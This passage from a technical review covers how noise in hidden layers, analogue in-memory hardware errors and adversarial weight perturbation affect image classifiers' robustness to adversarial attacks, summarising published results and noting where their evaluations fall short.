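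He et al. argued that the gain did not come from random gradients. Their network passed the standard checks for obfuscated gradients, and its advantage remained when the attack took 100 steps. But they did not run the direct test, which is to average the gradient over several random draws at each step. Dziedzic and Krishnan did average the gradient when they attacked the same design. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the design was about as robust as adversarial training alone at most perturbation lengths. Random Self-Ensemble combined with adversarial training did better than either method alone.

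#### Confusing an attacker who can only submit queries

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses hidden-layer noise for the narrower purpose of misleading black-box attackers. Such an attacker often tries a small change to the input and keeps it if the loss rises. Suppose a change raises the loss by 0.01, but noise gives each measurement of the loss a standard deviation of 0.02. An attacker who compares one measurement before the change with one after it will make the wrong choice 36% of the time.

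Averaging 100 queries for each measurement would reduce the error rate to about 0.02%, but would take 100 times as many queries. The paper assumes that small noise does not shift the average prediction, so adversarial examples for the original network remain adversarial for the noisy one, though the defence makes them harder to find.

### Noise shaped like an attack

Independent noise spreads over all the directions in a layer, so little of it falls along the few that an attack uses. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, instead concentrated the noise where attacks disturb the activations. They worked with a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing:

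1. Record a hidden layer's activations for clean images and for attacked versions of the same images.
2. Compute the covariance of the differences, which shows how far the attack moves each unit and which units move together.
3. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, scaled to a chosen average variance per unit.
4. Freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later ones on clean images with the noise present.

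For comparison, they kept the average variance the same but removed the correlations between units, or gave every unit equal, independent noise. The table shows accuracy with the noise in the second convolutional layer. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.16, about 41 brightness levels.

| Disturbance | Correlated noise | Different variance per unit, no correlation | Equal independent noise | No noise |
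|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

If the layer had 512 units with an average variance of 2, independent noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 in every direction. Correlated noise with the same total variance, but a tenth of it along one attack direction, would have a standard deviation of about 10 in that direction. The later layers would train on disturbances much more like those an attack causes.

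Preble and colleagues do not report averaging attacks over the noise, so the PGD figures may overstate the protection. The high scores under Square Attack are even weaker evidence, because that attack compares outputs from successive queries and random noise can make those comparisons unreliable. PGD-based adversarial training also did better than correlated noise, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% when the limit was 0.1.

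Noise in the fully connected layers helped less than noise in the convolutional ones. In the first convolutional layer, at a limit of 0.1, accuracy was 56% with uncorrelated noise that had a separate variance for each unit, and 49% with correlated noise.

Noise modelled on one attack protected against others. More surprisingly, so did noise modelled on the network's response to random input noise. At a limit of 0.18, this second kind of noise gave 33% accuracy under the attack with automatic step sizes, compared with 25% for noise modelled on that attack. Random input noise can therefore reveal directions inside the network that attacks also use. The gain in robustness was not general, because noise modelled on rotation or blur helped mainly against the same change.

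Earlier, in 2020, Joel Dapello and colleagues had found that fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex, together with random spiking, protected image classifiers from attack. In 2021 they traced the effect to how noise interacts with the geometry of a network's representations. If noise spreads a clean image's activations over a region that also contains those of its attacked version, the later layers learn to give both the right label. Evgenii Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2020) applied correlated noise to the weights and learned the correlations by backpropagation.

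Internal noise can help against random disturbances too. *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers* (2024) reports that classifiers with more internal noise resisted random image corruption better, until the noise became too strong for training to converge. The paper calls these corruptions adversarial attacks, but they were not chosen to fool the model. Noise at the input can also help a network cope with internal noise. In a model of biological neurons, Basalyga and Salinas found that some noise in the input neurons improved performance when the connections had noise proportional to their strength. Connections chosen to cope with noise in the input neurons also coped better with their own noise.

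#### Attacks aimed at the hidden layers

Ukita and Ohki (2023) made images that differed greatly from the originals in their pixels but were close to them in a hidden layer. The network misclassified these images. Adding noise to the hidden layer protected against them, but adding noise to the input did not. This is consistent with each kind of noise covering small distances in the space where it is added.

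*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) tested an attack and a defence based on random hidden features. Its method, which combines hidden features from several versions of an image, improved that defence slightly. When the attack was limited to a maximum perturbation size, the new method alone did better than the hidden-feature defence. The advantage of hidden-layer noise may therefore depend on letting the attacker make large changes to the pixels.

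### Input attacks on analogue hardware

Analogue chips add internal errors without extra computation, so several groups have asked whether these errors also protect against adversarial images. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, simulated a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 on grids of memory devices. They compared attackers who assumed exact digital arithmetic with attackers who could use the analogue hardware. The table gives accuracy for the least exact of their three grids.

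| Attack | Digital network | Analogue, attacker assumes digital | Analogue, attacker uses the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |
| Transfer from substitute networks, 4/255 | 18.9% | 30.4% | 1.3% |

Most of the protection came from the attacker modelling the hardware incorrectly. When the attacker ignored the rounding, rounding the image to 4 bits gave 55.3% accuracy under the first attack, almost the same as the analogue grid gave. When attackers trained their substitute models on the analogue network's outputs, that network did much worse than the digital one.

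Averaging would not have strengthened these attacks, because the simulation gives the same error every time for the same voltages and weights. The 28.8% may still be too high, because the attack ran the image forward through the simulated hardware but computed its gradients as if the arithmetic were exact.

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran the test on a real IBM chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. A CIFAR-10 network reached 84.3% clean accuracy on the chip. PGD, Square Attack and a one-pixel attack all succeeded less often there than on a digital accelerator using the same retrained weights. The success rate counted only images each system had classified correctly, so the chip's lower clean accuracy does not explain the difference.

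They then gave the attacker full access to the chip. The attacker estimated the stored weights from measured inputs and outputs and used the estimates to compute gradients. This worked better than attacking a software model of the chip, but less well than attacking the digital accelerator. The main description of the attack includes no averaging over repeated runs, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

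In simulation, Lammie and colleagues compared noise sources scaled to reduce clean accuracy equally. Noise added to multiplication results protected the network more than noise in the weights. Errors set once, when the chip was programmed, gave as much protection as noise redrawn during use, which suggests that changing gradients were not the main cause of the protection. These fixed errors made accuracy vary more between simulated chips, as expected when a single draw affects every image.

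Training for hardware faults can also improve adversarial robustness. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a significant improvement even when the training covered only some of the faults that later occurred in the network.

### When adversarial training weakens the interior

Networks that are more robust to input perturbations are not always more robust to errors in their internal computations. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, moved ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets from exact arithmetic to simulated analogue crossbars and measured the loss of accuracy on clean images. On the more exact crossbar, ordinary networks lost 3.4 percentage points on average and adversarially trained networks lost 6.2. On the less exact crossbar,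 the losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. The largest loss was 20.1 points, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network.

Hardware errors were larger relative to the signal in the later layers of the adversarially trained networks, and these networks' ReLU layers filtered out less of the disturbance. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training's tendency to find sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. They did not vary sharpness on its own, so this explanation is untested.

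The analogue errors also reduced accuracy under weak attacks and raised it only under stronger ones. With white-box attacks made for exact arithmetic, accuracy began to improve once the perturbation limit exceeded the one used in training, and the gain reached 5 to 10 points. Roy and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who used the hardware would remove much of this gain.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang proposed in 2020, addresses sharp minima directly. It disturbs the input and the weights together during training:

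$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta+v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The weight change v is the same for the whole batch of images, and its length in each layer is at most a small fraction of the length of that layer's weights. Training first finds adversarial images, then uses them to update the weights much as sharpness-aware minimisation does with clean images.

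On RobustBench, a network trained with TRADES and weight perturbation has 56.17% robust accuracy, about three points more than a network of the same design trained with TRADES alone, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. The finished network contains no noise, so random gradients cannot explain the gain. This makes it better evidence than the randomised defences that robustness to weight changes can support robustness at the input. RobustBench does not test the reverse, which would require running both networks on the same noisy hardware.
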